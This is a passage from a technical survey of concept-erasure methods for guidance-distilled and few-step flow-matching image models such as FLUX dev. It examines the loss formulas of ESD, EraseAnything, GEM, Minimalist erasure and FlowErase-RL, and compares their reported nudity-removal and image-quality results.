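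Ziv and Sharif argue that built-in guidance degrades the target for erasure by inflating the concept direction. The ideal case suggests otherwise for FLUX dev, because the longer vector is exactly what a sampler would have produced from an ordinary model. The extra length would be harmful only if the direction had also changed.

The lengths aren't enough to determine that. An exact student's concept directions at scales 1 and 3.5 would be parallel. The nearest evidence is a comparison with FLUX schnell, whose concept direction is almost perpendicular to FLUX dev's. When Ziv and Sharif raised FLUX dev's scale, the cosine between the two models' directions rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. If raising the scale had only lengthened FLUX dev's vector, the cosine would not have changed, so the small rise is compatible with a nearly constant direction. This is weak support, however, because two very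 different vectors can both be nearly perpendicular to a third.

### The null-prompt output moves too

The ideal case also requires the null-prompt output to stay the same at every guidance scale, but in FLUX dev its length changes. Ziv and Sharif report the average length in each of ten equal bands of noise level. Raising the scale from 1 to 3.5 shortens the null-prompt velocity by about 7 units in the lowest band and lengthens it by 5 to 26 units in the others. The largest change is between σ = 0.8 and σ = 0.9, where the average length rises from 728 to 754.

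This is less than 4% of the velocity, but erasure depends on the much smaller difference between two velocities. The length of the null-prompt output changes by an average of 14 units over the ten bands. The vector moves at least that far, and possibly further, since it can also turn. The average concept direction is 17.8 units long at scale 1 and 64.1 at the model's usual scale of 3.5, so the null-prompt output moves by at least a fifth of the concept direction's length at 3.5.

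The distillation method of Meng and colleagues suggests a possible cause. Their loss gives the empty prompt the same target at every guidance scale, but the student trains on that target only if its training data include empty captions. Otherwise the student learns how the scale changes captioned images, and it can apply some of that change to the empty prompt too. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed whether it used empty captions.

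The effect on erasure is probably small. Below σ = 0.9, the prompted output for "nudity" changes length by almost the same amount as the null-prompt output. If the two vectors change in the same way, the change cancels when the training program subtracts them. The edited model would still move away from the concept, but from a slightly different starting point, FLUX dev's null-prompt output at scale 3.5 instead of the teacher's unguided one.

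### Erasing at scale 1

If built-in guidance did spoil the concept direction, a developer could turn it off during erasure by setting the guidance scale to 1. Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything, whose losses include the ESD loss. They changed only the guidance scale used in training, then generated images at each model's normal scale (3.5 for FLUX dev and 5 for FLUX SCFM).

| Model | Scale during erasure | NudeNet unsafe rate | SD-Checker unsafe rate | HPSv2 |
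|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX dev | not erased | 0.2562 | 0.6108 | 0.2938 |
| | 3.5 | 0.0816 | 0.4554 | 0.2936 |
| | 1 | 0.1376 | 0.5152 | 0.2943 |
| FLUX SCFM | not erased | 0.3282 | 0.7074 | 0.2781 |
| | 5 | 0.1628 | 0.5614 | 0.2787 |
| | 1 | 0.2634 | 0.6800 | 0.2788 |

Training at scale 1 made erasure worse on both models. On FLUX dev, EraseAnything cut the number of images that NudeNet flagged by 68% when trained at the normal scale, but by only 46% when trained at scale 1. On FLUX SCFM, the reduction fell from 50% to 20%. Image quality hardly changed.

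One explanation is that the target was too weak. At scale 1, the concept direction is less than a third as long, so the target lies much closer to the null-prompt output. Ordinary ESD works with the same short target because the sampler later multiplies the edit by the guidance scale. If FLUX dev's scale input multiplied the edit in the same way, training at scale 1 would have worked just as well.

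The other explanation is a mismatch between training and use. The loss at scale 1 constrains the network's output only at scale 1, and nothing forces the edit to grow when a user sets the scale to 3.5. In the extreme case, the edit adds the same fixed shift at every scale. With η = 1, training at scale 1 teaches a shift of −2·δ, from v(z, ∅) + δ to v(z, ∅) − δ. At scale 3.5 the model would then return

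v(z, ∅) + 3.5·δ − 2·δ = v(z, ∅) + 1.5·δ

which still points towards the concept, as ordinary guidance at scale 1.5 would. On FLUX SCFM at scale 5, the remainder would be 3·δ.

The results are consistent with the edit carrying over only partly to higher guidance scales. FLUX SCFM has a larger gap between the two scales than FLUX dev and loses more of its erasure. But it also uses a different number of steps, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

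So the short target probably does harm only because of the mismatch. Training at scale 1 with η = 6 could separate the two, since it would teach a shift of −7·δ, the same as training at scale 3.5 with η = 1. If this restored the erasure, the short target would be the cause. If it didn't, the edit must depend on the scale at which the network learned it.

A developer should erase a concept from FLUX dev at the guidance scale people will use, but users can change that scale. If the edit were a fixed shift learned at scale 3.5, it would exactly cancel the concept direction at scale 7, and above that the model would move towards the concept again. Sensible precautions are to measure the unsafe rate at several scales and perhaps to draw the scale at random during erasure, as Meng and colleagues do during distillation.

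### Does ESD depend on classifier-free guidance?

Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026) object in *PECKER* that ESD "still relies on CFG [classifier-free guidance], limiting applicability to non-CFG diffusion models". They replace the negative-guidance target with a positive one, so that when a prompt names the erased concept, the model learns to produce something else, such as "a middle-aged man" for Brad Pitt.

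PECKER builds on *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024), which erases a concept while distilling a diffusion model into a one-step generator and needs no training images. The method uses three networks: the generator, a frozen copy of the original diffusion model, and a network that learns to denoise the generator's images, so that its estimates reflect what the generator currently produces. The training program adds noise to a generated image and compares the denoising network's estimate for the erased prompt with the frozen copy's estimate for the replacement prompt. It then updates the generator to reduce the difference. For all other prompts, both networks receive the same prompt, which keeps the generator close to the original model. The loss has no null prompt or negative strength.

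Ma, Deng and colleagues add a mask to this procedure. They compute how strongly each weight affects the noise-prediction loss on examples of the erased concept, and when training on that concept they update only the weights whose effect exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mask raised the share of forgotten images from 93.7% to 98.8% and left image quality for the other classes almost unchanged.

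On the I2P prompts, Ma, Deng and colleagues report inappropriate content in 3.2% of PECKER's images, against 16.9% for ESD-u and 28.5% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. But for nudity they also used negative prompting, replacing the null prompt with explicit keywords, so their best result relies on a form of guidance. In their celebrity test, a face detector recognised Brad Pitt in only 0.4% of the images with faces, but 18.9% of PECKER's images had no face, compared with 10.4% before erasure. All of their text-to-image tests used Stable Diffusion, so they don't show how PECKER would perform on FLUX.

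The objection is also too broad. ESD needs a prompted and a null-prompt prediction during training, which FLUX dev provides, but it doesn't need the sampler to run a second pass. In tests by Ziv and Sharif, ESD reduced NudeNet's unsafe rate on FLUX dev from 25.6% to 5.7%, with no loss in HPSv2. On SD3.5 Large, which uses ordinary two-pass guidance, the rate fell from 24.3% to 8.2%. The models differ in many other ways, and Ziv and Sharif tuned the settings for each, but guidance distillation didn't stop ESD from working. The objection may apply better to models whose guidance scale nobody can set or find out.

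### Negative prompts without a second pass

What FLUX dev does lose is the ordinary negative prompt. In a two-pass model, a user can enter an unwanted concept n in place of the null prompt, and the sampler uses

v(z, n) + ω·[v(z, c) − v(z, n)]

FLUX dev's single pass has no input for n. A student that matched its teacher exactly would return the teacher's unguided predictions at scale 1, so a user could set the scale to 1 and run two passes. This would double the compute per step and would work only if the distillation covered scale 1.

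In few-step models, even a second pass doesn't help. When Guo and Du (2025) tried it on SD3.5 Turbo in *VSF*, with "lake" as the negative prompt for a winter landscape, the lake stayed and the trees became badly oversaturated. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that after one large step the two predictions imply very different pictures, so extrapolating from one past the other produces artefacts.

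Both groups therefore apply the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers. Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) computes each layer's output twice, as Z⁺ for the user's prompt and Z⁻ for the negative prompt, and extrapolates:

Z⁺ + φ·(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

It then caps the size of the result and blends it with Z⁺ to keep it within the range the network can handle. On FLUX this adds 87% to the time per step, nearly as much as the 100% that a full second pass would add.

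Chen and colleagues tested NAG on FLUX dev, but their measurements used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", which tests picture quality. Their evidence that NAG removes content is mostly examples, such as glasses or a tiger disappearing from FLUX schnell's images. They also ran a user study on a four-step version of SDXL, pairing prompts such as "A photo of a pet" with negative prompts such as "Cat". Participants preferred NAG to NASA, an earlier attention method, but Chen and colleagues didn't count how often the unwanted content disappeared. They acknowledge that NAG sometimes fails to suppress a concept fully.

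Value Sign Flip (VSF) lets the image tokens attend to both the positive and negative prompts, but flips the sign of the negative prompt's values. The more a part of the image resembles the unwanted concept, the more strongly it attends to the negative prompt and the more the layer subtracts there. The strength of the subtraction therefore varies across the image, whereas ESD's η is constant.

Guo and Du measured removal directly on 200 prompt pairs in which the unwanted element is an essential part of the object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model judged whether the element was missing, whether the image otherwise followed the prompt, and how good the image looked. All rows except the last are for SD3.5 Turbo.

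| Method | Unwanted element missing | Prompt followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| NAG, default settings | 0.220 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger settings | 0.320 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.380 | 0.970 | 0.867 |
| VSF, cautious settings | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong settings | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |

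On FLUX schnell, VSF raised the share of images without the unwanted element from 22% to 41%, after Guo and Du had exaggerated the negative prompt's text vectors. The strongest setting still left the element in almost half the images. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on whether the element was missing only 85% of the time.

Neither group measured nudity removal, or the removal of any content on FLUX dev. Both methods run only at generation time, so they can replace the negative prompt for a cooperative user but can't protect a published model.

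## Methods that train on velocities step by step: EraseAnything and GEM

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced *EraseAnything*, the first method designed to build erasure into the weights of flow-matching transformers, and tested it on FLUX dev. The method trains a LoRA with four losses, two to remove the concept and two to protect everything else.

### The first loss and its misprint

The first loss is meant to be ESD's. Write v′ for the edited model's velocity and v for the frozen original's. The preprint then gives the loss as the average of

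v′(z, c) − η·‖v(z, c) − v(z, ∅)‖²

This can't be right, because it subtracts a number from a vector and never compares the edited model's output with a target. Extending the norm to cover the whole expression would make the target η·[v(z, c) − v(z, ∅)]. That target would fail the test for converting between noise and velocity, because its coefficients sum to zero instead of one. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the concept's velocity is 0.2 and the ESD target is −1.4, it would be 0.8, on the wrong side of the concept's velocity.

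*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with two of the same authors, gives the ESD loss in its usual form, where the target is the null-prompt velocity minus η times the concept direction. This matches the account in *FlowErase-OPD*, so the formula in *EraseAnything* is almost certainly a misprint. *EraseAnything* uses η = 1 and *EraseAnything++* uses η = 2.

### Lowering attention to the concept's words

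The second loss acts on attention. Each attention layer in FLUX computes a map W of how strongly each text or image token draws on every other. The column for the word "soccer" shows which parts of the picture depend on that word. Gao and colleagues first tried setting the concept's columns to zero during generation. This removed the concept, but it came back when the prompt contained a misspelling such as "soccerrs" or used the word twice.

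They therefore train the LoRA to lower those columns itself, using their sum as a loss:

sum of W[:, :, i] over the concept's tokens i

The weights in each row of an attention map add up to one, so attention taken from the concept's words moves to other tokens. Gao and colleagues blame poor early results on the LoRA overfitting to the positions of the words. They now shuffle the word order of each training prompt, since FLUX generates similar pictures from shuffled prompts.

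For text tokens, the LoRA changes only the query and key projections, which are used to compute attention weights. The value projections, which determine what information passes between tokens, proved too numerically sensitive to train. The resulting file is 3.57 MB per concept.

### Protecting other concepts

The third loss is ordinary flow matching. The original model generates six to ten pictures from a prompt. The training program mixes their latents x with fresh noise n and trains the edited model on

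‖(n − x) − v′(z, c)‖²

These are re-noised latents, made from finished images, whereas the first loss uses on-policy latents, which come from a sampling run.

This loss has two weaknesses. The first shows up in Gao and colleagues' example prompt, "a nude girl", from which they want to preserve "girl". If the generated pictures show nudity and the training prompt still contains "nude", the third loss trains the model to produce what the first loss removes. The second weakness is that FLUX dev has guidance built into its velocities, and guided velocities generally don't minimise the flow-matching loss, even on the model's own pictures, so the loss would change the model somewhat even if there were nothing to repair.

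Fan and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the edited model with the frozen one on prompts p for other concepts:

‖v(z, p) − v′(z, p)‖²

This is exactly zero for the unedited model.

The fourth loss compares the attention features of words. For the concept "nude", a program finds a synonym such as "naked", and GPT-4o suggests unrelated or loosely related words, of which training uses three at a time. With F for the feature of the concept's word, F_syn for the synonym's and F_k for the others', the loss is

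log( Σ exp(F·F_k/τ) / exp(F·F_syn/τ) )

where τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between the words. Gao and colleagues want the model to treat "nude" like an unrelated word, so they aim to pull F towards the F_k and away from F_syn. To get there, they start from the standard contrastive loss, which does the opposite, and swap the numerator and denominator. But they also drop the minus sign in front of the logarithm, and since −log(a/b) = log(b/a), the two changes cancel out. Minimising the printed loss pulls "nude" towards "naked".

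Fan and colleagues give the same formula. Either the code uses a different sign, or the loss works differently from the description. The loss could still be useful, since tying "nude" to "naked" might help the erasure spread from one word to the other. When Fan and colleagues left out the synonyms, NudeNet's detections rose from 182 to 251, which fits either explanation. Leaving out the unrelated words barely changed the number of detections (181) but worsened the FID from 21.67 to 23.08.

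### Balancing erasure and preservation

Gao and colleagues describe the training as a two-level problem. Among all LoRAs that minimise the two erasure losses, they look for the one that best preserves other concepts. In practice, the algorithm alternates between one update with the erasure losses, at a learning rate of 0.001, and one with the preservation losses, at 0.0005. The algorithm does not prevent the second update from partly undoing the first.

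Fan and colleagues replace this with a constraint. At each step, they want to reduce the erasure loss as fast as possible without letting the preservation loss rise faster than a small tolerance ε. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the two losses. The best direction is then g_e + λ·g_p, with

λ = max( 0, (−g_e·g_p − ε) / ‖g_p‖² )

If the two gradients don't conflict by more than ε, λ is zero and the erasure update is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of the preservation gradient to keep the conflict within ε.

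Calculating both gradients separately would double the compute, so the program estimates λ instead. It raises λ when the preservation loss has grown too fast and lowers it otherwise, then makes a single update on the erasure loss plus λ times the preservation loss. Since λ starts at zero, the preservation loss has no effect until erasure makes it grow too fast.

To test this, Fan and colleagues erased celebrities and measured CLIP scores for the erased people (lower is better) and for others (higher is better).

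| Balancing method | Erased | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Fixed λ = 10 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| PCGrad | 24.1 | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| EraseAnything++ | 20.1 | 28.2 | 8.1 |

PCGrad, a general method for handling conflicting losses, treats them all equally. Here it protected the other celebrities but erased less. The comparison with fixed weights is less convincing, because the two weights tested differ by a factor of 100 and a weight near 1 might have done much better.

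### Results on FLUX dev

Both papers measure nudity by running all 4,703 I2P prompts and counting the body parts that NudeNet detects with a confidence above 0.6, so their figures are comparable. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 377 of the unedited model's 605 detections, so the table also gives the count without them. The FID and CLIP scores come from 10,000 everyday captions in the COCO collection. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) is a closed-form method.

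| Method | All detections | Without armpits, bellies, feet | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 605 | 228 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 199 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 107 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| UCE | 173 | 58 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 76 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 58 | 21.67 | 30.35 |

EraseAnything removed two thirds of the more explicit detections with little loss of quality. UCE removed more but damaged ordinary pictures far more. The original paper lists a single ESD result of 506, which the sequel identifies as ESD-x, the variant less suited to erasing nudity. ESD-u, a fairer comparison, roughly halved the explicit detections.

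The improvement from EraseAnything to EraseAnything++ comes partly from a higher negative strength, η. With η = 1, as in the original, EraseAnything++ leaves 231 detections, more than EraseAnything's 199. With η = 1.5 it leaves 201 and has slightly better quality scores than EraseAnything (FID 21.59, CLIP 30.39), so the new balancing method seems to preserve quality a little better at about equal removal. Raising η to 4 reduces the detections to 151 but worsens the FID to 23.04. Raising the tolerance, ε, from 0 to 0.2 similarly reduces detections from 236 to 160 but worsens the FID from 21.43 to 22.83.

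To see what each loss contributes, Gao and colleagues erased 50 celebrities one at a time and trained a classifier to recognise faces.

| Losses used | Erased celebrity recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD + attention | 15.3% | 82.1% |
| ESD + flow matching | 20.5% | 77.9% |
| ESD + contrastive | 16.1% | 85.6% |
| All except ESD | 15.8% | 80.2% |
| All four | 14.9% | 88.5% |

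Dropping the ESD loss hardly weakened the erasure, so the attention and contrastive losses can remove a celebrity nearly as well without the negative-guidance target. ESD with flow matching did worst on both measures, which would make sense if the flow-matching loss does make the model relearn the concept. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with their new preservation loss, the same pair gave the best preservation but again the weakest erasure.

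The two papers also cover objects, artistic styles and relationships such as "kiss". For objects, Gao and colleagues report that their method lowered accuracy to 12.5% for the erased concept and 18.6% for its synonyms. The figures for Concept Ablation, an older method that retrains the model to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a harmless one, were 14.8% and 27.3%. The preservation results are harder to trust, because the sequel repeats these erasure figures but gives 26.7% for preservation where the original gives 91.7%. Those two percentages can't be on the same scale.

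Both versions remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Prompts from ReFlux, an attack on erased models, brought the concept back in 89% of cases for EraseAnything and 86% for EraseAnything++. Fan and colleagues claim the lowest attack success rates on every benchmark, but their table shows ESD-x doing as well on ReFlux and having a lower rate on Ring-A-Bell, another set of adversarial prompts (11% against 23%).

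*Z-Erase* (2026) applies erasure to single-stream transformers, in which text and image tokens share the same weights, so an edit meant for the prompt also changes how the model processes the image. On Z-Image Turbo, which runs for nine steps, existing fine-tuning methods made generation collapse unless they used the paper's method of separating the text and image streams. The settings (η = 2, 1,000 training steps) match those of EraseAnything++, which suggests that *Z-Erase* mainly changes where training edits the model and keeps the same training target.

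### GEM: attraction and repulsion

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, replace the negative-guidance target with two predictions from the frozen model, which they call the teacher. For each latent, the teacher predicts one velocity for the unwanted concept c and another for a harmless alternative a, known as the anchor. The training program measures how far the edited model's prediction for c is from each:

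d₊ = ‖v′(z, c) − v(z, a)‖

d₋ = ‖v′(z, c) − v(z, c)‖

and minimises

max( 0, d₊ − ρ·d₋ )

The first distance pulls the edited model toward the anchor, and the second pushes it away from the concept with a strength set by the weight ρ. Grebe and colleagues write ρ as η, but it is not the negative strength of ESD.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference from ESD. The first coordinate represents a person and the second represents nudity. All velocities are relative to the null-prompt prediction, which is therefore (0, 0). The concept prompt gives (3, 4), and the anchor "a clothed person" gives (3, 0).

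| Loss | Where it leads | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative guidance, η = 1 (EraseAnything) | (−3, −4) | 10 |
| Negative guidance, η = 2 (EraseAnything++) | (−6, −8) | 15 |
| Attraction to the anchor only | (3, 0) | 4 |
| GEM, ρ = 1 | any point closer to (3, 0) than to (3, 4), e.g. just past (3, 2) | 2 |

The negative-guidance targets steer the model away from people as well as nudity, which is one reason EraseAnything needs separate losses to protect other concepts. GEM has no such losses and relies on the anchor to keep the person in the image. It also doesn't need a null-prompt prediction. On a guidance-distilled model, the anchor's velocity already includes guidance and is one the sampler would use, while ESD extrapolates to a velocity that the original model may never predict.

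GEM's loss also has no single target, because it is zero whenever d₊ is no larger than ρ·d₋. On the straight line from the concept's velocity to the anchor's, the loss reaches zero 1/(1 + ρ) of the way along. Grebe and colleagues use ρ = 1 for nudity and gore, 2 for fictional characters and 5 for celebrities, which puts that point at a half, a third and a sixth of the way, respectively.

The paper describes larger values of ρ as strengthening the repulsion for sharply defined concepts. They do strengthen it in each update, but they also make training stop sooner. Stopping sooner may help preserve similar people, since turning Einstein into someone else requires a smaller change than removing nudity. The boundary at which training stops is only a rough guide to the final model, because updates can overshoot it and training on one latent also changes the predictions for others.

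### The link to trajectory-based unlearning

Grebe and colleagues derive their method from *EraseFlow* (2025), which takes a whole sampling run for a safe prompt and trains the model to make that run more likely under a prompt that names the unwanted concept. They show that this is nearly the same as matching velocities.

Let ẑ be a latent from the safe run and ẑ′ the next one, after a step of length d. The edited model, given the unwanted prompt, would step to ẑ − d·v′(ẑ, c). Now treat this step as slightly random, with a normal distribution of variance s² around that point. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the step that the safe run really took is

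−(d²/2s²) · ‖v′(ẑ, c) − (ẑ − ẑ′)/d‖²

The fraction (ẑ − ẑ′)/d is the velocity the safe run followed, which is the prediction for the safe prompt. Making the safe run more likely therefore means moving the edited model's velocity for c towards the anchor's velocity at each step.

The derivation also needs an approximation, because EraseFlow maximises the likelihood only indirectly. It minimises the squared difference between the log-likelihood and a large offset, which raises the likelihood as long as the log-likelihood stays below the offset. When Grebe and colleagues lowered the offset below zero, training broke down about ten steps later. At the usual settings, the simplified losses gave results within the normal variation between EraseFlow runs. The link therefore holds for EraseFlow as normally used, but it isn't a general mathematical equivalence.

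GEM also trains on several consecutive steps, but only the first few, where the noise is high and the layout takes shape. It takes its latents from a run for the unwanted concept instead of the safe one, which is why it needs the repulsion. For nudity, GEM processes ten latents from each run in parallel, while ESD uses one latent per run. The erasure takes 250 updates and about three and a half minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with 32 minutes for ESD.

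### How well GEM erases

The unsafe rates below are the percentage of FLUX dev images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts with a confidence above 0.6. The I2P column covers only the 931 prompts related to nudity. T2I-RiskyPrompts has more explicit prompts, and the basic prompts are plain requests such as "a photo of a naked person".

| Method | I2P | T2I-RiskyPrompts | Ring-A-Bell | Basic | FID |
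|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 20.2% | 51.6% | 63.9% | 77% | 0 |
| ESD | 17.6% | 46.9% | 62.1% | 56% | 4.12 |
| UCE | 18.7% | 49.3% | 55.4% | 73% | 2.47 |
| Concept Ablation | 12.4% | 32.8% | 47.2% | 53% | 8.12 |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 45.2% | 48.4% | 42% | 3.81 |
| GEM | 6.8% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 10% | 8.20 |

GEM had a lower nudity rate than every other method, including EraseFlow, on every prompt set. The FID here measures distance from the unedited model's images, so it can't be compared with the FID in the EraseAnything papers. By this measure, GEM changed ordinary images about twice as much as ESD or EraseAnything. Concept Ablation changed them about as much as GEM but removed much less nudity. Concept Ablation uses only attraction, so GEM's use of repulsion may explain its advantage, but the two methods also train on different latents. Grebe and colleagues say they have only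 begun to separate these effects.

For EraseAnything, they used the nudity checkpoint that its developers had released. It lowered the rate on the I2P prompts by only 12%, no more than ESD did, although it did better than ESD on Ring-A-Bell and the basic prompts. The prompts and counting method differ from those behind the two-thirds reduction in explicit detections reported above, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make EraseAnything's lead over ESD look much less certain. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, ESD did better than EraseAnything on FLUX dev.

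The baselines' results vary even more. ESD reduced the unsafe rate on FLUX dev by 78% in Ziv and Sharif's tests but by 13% or less on the I2P and T2I-RiskyPrompts sets here. UCE removed the most nudity and did the most damage in Gao and colleagues' tests, but in this table it changed the model least and removed hardly any. UCE's results probably differ because Gao and colleagues applied it to the attention projections, while Grebe and colleagues applied it to the layers that first take in the text. A poor result for an older method on FLUX may therefore reflect how researchers adapted it.

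For gore, GEM lowered the unsafe rate on prompts mentioning blood from 84% to 51%, while ESD lowered it to 74%. Q16, a detector of disturbing images, measured these rates. On basic prompts, GEM removed gore completely.

To test the erasure of people and characters, Grebe and colleagues generated 100 images per concept and used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the figure in each. Each cell gives the number of images that still showed the erased figure, followed by the average recognition rate for three similar figures that should have been unaffected.

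| Erased figure | ESD | UCE | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 1, 55% | 0, 77% | 1, 83% |
| Angela Merkel | 0, 68% | 0, 73% | 0, 75% |
| Stitch | 0, 92% | 0, 95% | 0, 93% |
| Son Goku | 2, 71% | 1, 95% | 1, 77% |
| Stitch, on SD3.5 Medium | 6, 83% | not tested | 2, 90% |

All the methods removed the figures almost completely, so they differ in what else they damaged. GEM did best for celebrities, but UCE, which takes only 12 seconds, did better for cartoon characters. After GEM erased Son Goku, Gemini recognised Naruto, another anime character, in only 34% of the images meant to show him. The last row gives the only test outside FLUX, on SD3.5 Medium, a smaller relative of SD3.5 Large. GEM needed quite different settings there, with ρ = 0.2 and 500 updates instead of 100.

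## Methods that do without the negative-guidance target

EraseAnything and GEM train on velocities at individual steps, so they depend on what the model predicts partway through a run. In a distilled model, those predictions may already contain guidance or cover a large part of the path in one step. A developer can avoid relying on them by training on the finished image or by editing the layers that process the prompt.

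### Comparing finished images

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, start from two requirements. Images generated for the unwanted concept c should give no sign of it, and images for any other prompt p should keep their original distribution. With P for the original model's probabilities and P′ for the edited model's, they minimise

average of log P′(c | x) + β·KL( P(x | p) ‖ P′(x | p) )

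The average is over images x that the edited model generates for c. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The weight β balances preservation against erasure.

Bayes' rule turns the first term into something a program can estimate:

log P′(c | x) = log P′(x | c) − log P′(x) + constant

Zhang and colleagues assume that the edit hardly changes the model's unprompted images, so they replace P′(x) with the original model's P(x | ∅). Apart from the constant, the first term then becomes KL( P′(x | c) ‖ P(x | ∅) ), which is smallest when the edited model treats the concept's name as an empty prompt. ESD with η = 0 has the same goal but applies it one step at a time.

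The next simplification relies on the sampler being deterministic, which makes a whole run a function F(n, c) that turns the starting noise n into one image. The divergence between two image distributions is never larger than the average divergence between the outputs for the same starting noise. But each of those outputs is a single point, and the divergence between two different points is infinite. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat every output as the centre of a narrow normal distribution. The divergence is then proportional to the squared distance between the two images, which gives the loss

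‖F′(n, c) − F(n, ∅)‖² + β·‖F′(n, p) − F(n, p)‖²

where F′ is the edited model's sampler and F the original's.

This loss is stricter than the objective it came from. The divergence only requires the two collections of images to match, while the loss requires each starting noise to lead to one particular image. Background differences therefore count as errors even after the concept is gone. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues select training prompts that produce consistent backgrounds, which lowered the detection rate for nudity after erasure from 28% to 4%. This selection would make little sense if the second image really came from an empty prompt, which would be unlikely to produce the same background, so the training probably compares a scene containing the concept with the same scene without it.

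### Gradients through the whole run

Changing one weight alters the velocity at every step, and each altered step changes the latents that follow. The gradient of the loss therefore has to pass backwards through the entire run, from the finished image to the starting noise. Ordinary backpropagation would keep the network's activations for every step in memory, which is impractical for a model with 12 billion weights.

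Zhang and colleagues store only the latents between steps, which are small. During backpropagation, they rerun one step at a time to recover its activations, compute the gradient, and discard the activations. Memory use is therefore almost independent of the number of steps.

The method's drawback is the computation it needs. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, each sampling step takes the equivalent of about five forward passes: two forward passes and one backward pass through the edited model, and one forward pass through the original. One training image would take the equivalent of 20 forward passes on a four-step model but 250 on FLUX dev with its usual 50 steps, so the method needs much less computation after few-step distillation.

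It also avoids the choice of loss weighting that complicates ESD on velocities, because the gradient automatically weights each step by its effect on the final image. With a single step, the finished latent is n − v(n, c), and the erasure term reduces to

‖v′(n, c) − v(n, ∅)‖²

This is the ESD loss for velocities with η = 0, applied to pure noise. Judging the finished image is therefore the same as judging the prediction on a one-step model, and the two approaches differ only when there are several steps.

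Zhang and colleagues also derive a version of their loss that compares each step separately. They argue that its estimates would be noisier because it sums more averages, but a sum of more terms isn't necessarily noisier, and gradients through a long sampling run can also be unstable.

### What the masks remove

Zhang and colleagues switch off neurons instead of adjusting weights. For each neuron, they learn a number that sets how much of its output to keep, then round it to 0 or 1. They hope that removing connections will make the model more resistant to adversarial prompts than fine-tuning does, since fine-tuning may leave the concept in the network and only make it harder to reach.

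They tested this on FLUX schnell, with 400 updates on one H100 GPU and 20 training prompts for each concept. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity according to NudeNet. P4D is another set of adversarial prompts, and the Ring-A-Bell column averages three sets.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 64 | 30 | 47 | 81 | 40.4 |
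| ESD | 22 | 23 | 36 | 53 | 43.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 42 | 22 | 31 | 60 | 75.4 |
| Minimalist | 4 | 9 | 19 | 16 | 41.3 |

The new method removed the most nudity on every set and changed the FID least. However, a language model wrote the "ordinary" prompts, and some strangely describe nudity and clothing at once, such as a naked group "wearing clothes in the bathhouse". The I2P prompts are a better guide because they come from real users, and the nudity rate fell by 70% on them.

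Small objects were harder to erase. A vision-language model still recognised guns, knives and drugs in 43% of the images meant to show them, compared with 78% for ESD. For characters such as Batman, the recognition rate fell from 100% to 10%. Concept Ablation did almost as well at 11%, but its FID was worse, at 96.5 compared with 44.4 for the new method. The test of artistic styles is less informative, because the unedited FLUX schnell reproduced them recognisably in only 37% of images.

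These comparisons don't isolate the effect of judging finished images, because the baselines also edit the model differently, and the choice of layers has a large effect. For nudity, the detection rate was 34% after masking only the attention layers, 58% after masking only the feed-forward layers, 28% after masking only the normalisation layers, and 4% after masking the feed-forward and normalisation layers together. Training the same masks with a step-by-step loss would show how much of the improvement comes from the new objective.

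The number of training prompts also matters. With only one, 41% of images still showed nudity and the FID rose to 89.3. Zhang and colleagues could not mask individual weights or fine-tune the model after masking because their implementation runs on only one GPU.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Reinforcement learning also scores the finished image, but needs no gradient through the sampler. It requires only this score, called the reward, and the probability that the model would take the steps that produced the image. *FlowErase-RL* applies reinforcement learning to erasure through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first developed for language models.

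For each prompt, the model generates a group of images. Training scores each image by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average, then makes the steps that produced images with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A limit on how far one update can change these probabilities keeps training stable.

A flow-matching sampler has no such probabilities, since the starting noise determines every step. *FlowErase-RL* takes its solution from Flow-GRPO, an earlier method for training flow-matching models with rewards. For a step of length d, the sampler uses

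z′ = z − d·v − d·(g²/2σ)·n̂ + g·√d·ξ

Here n̂ = z + (1 − σ)·v is the model's noise estimate, ξ is fresh random noise, and g sets the amount of randomness. The first two terms are the usual Euler step. The third removes some additional predicted noise, and the last replaces it with new noise. For an ideal model and very small steps, the latents at each noise level keep the same distribution as before. The sampler can now reach different images from the same start. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution with variance g²·d, so the program can calculate how likely the step was under the old and new weights.

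Both conditions are doubtful for a few-step student. Its steps are large, and distillation may have changed its velocities so much that n̂ is no longer a good estimate of the noise. In a one-step model, the fresh noise would remain in the final image. Latent consistency models could be easier, because their samplers already add fresh noise between jumps.

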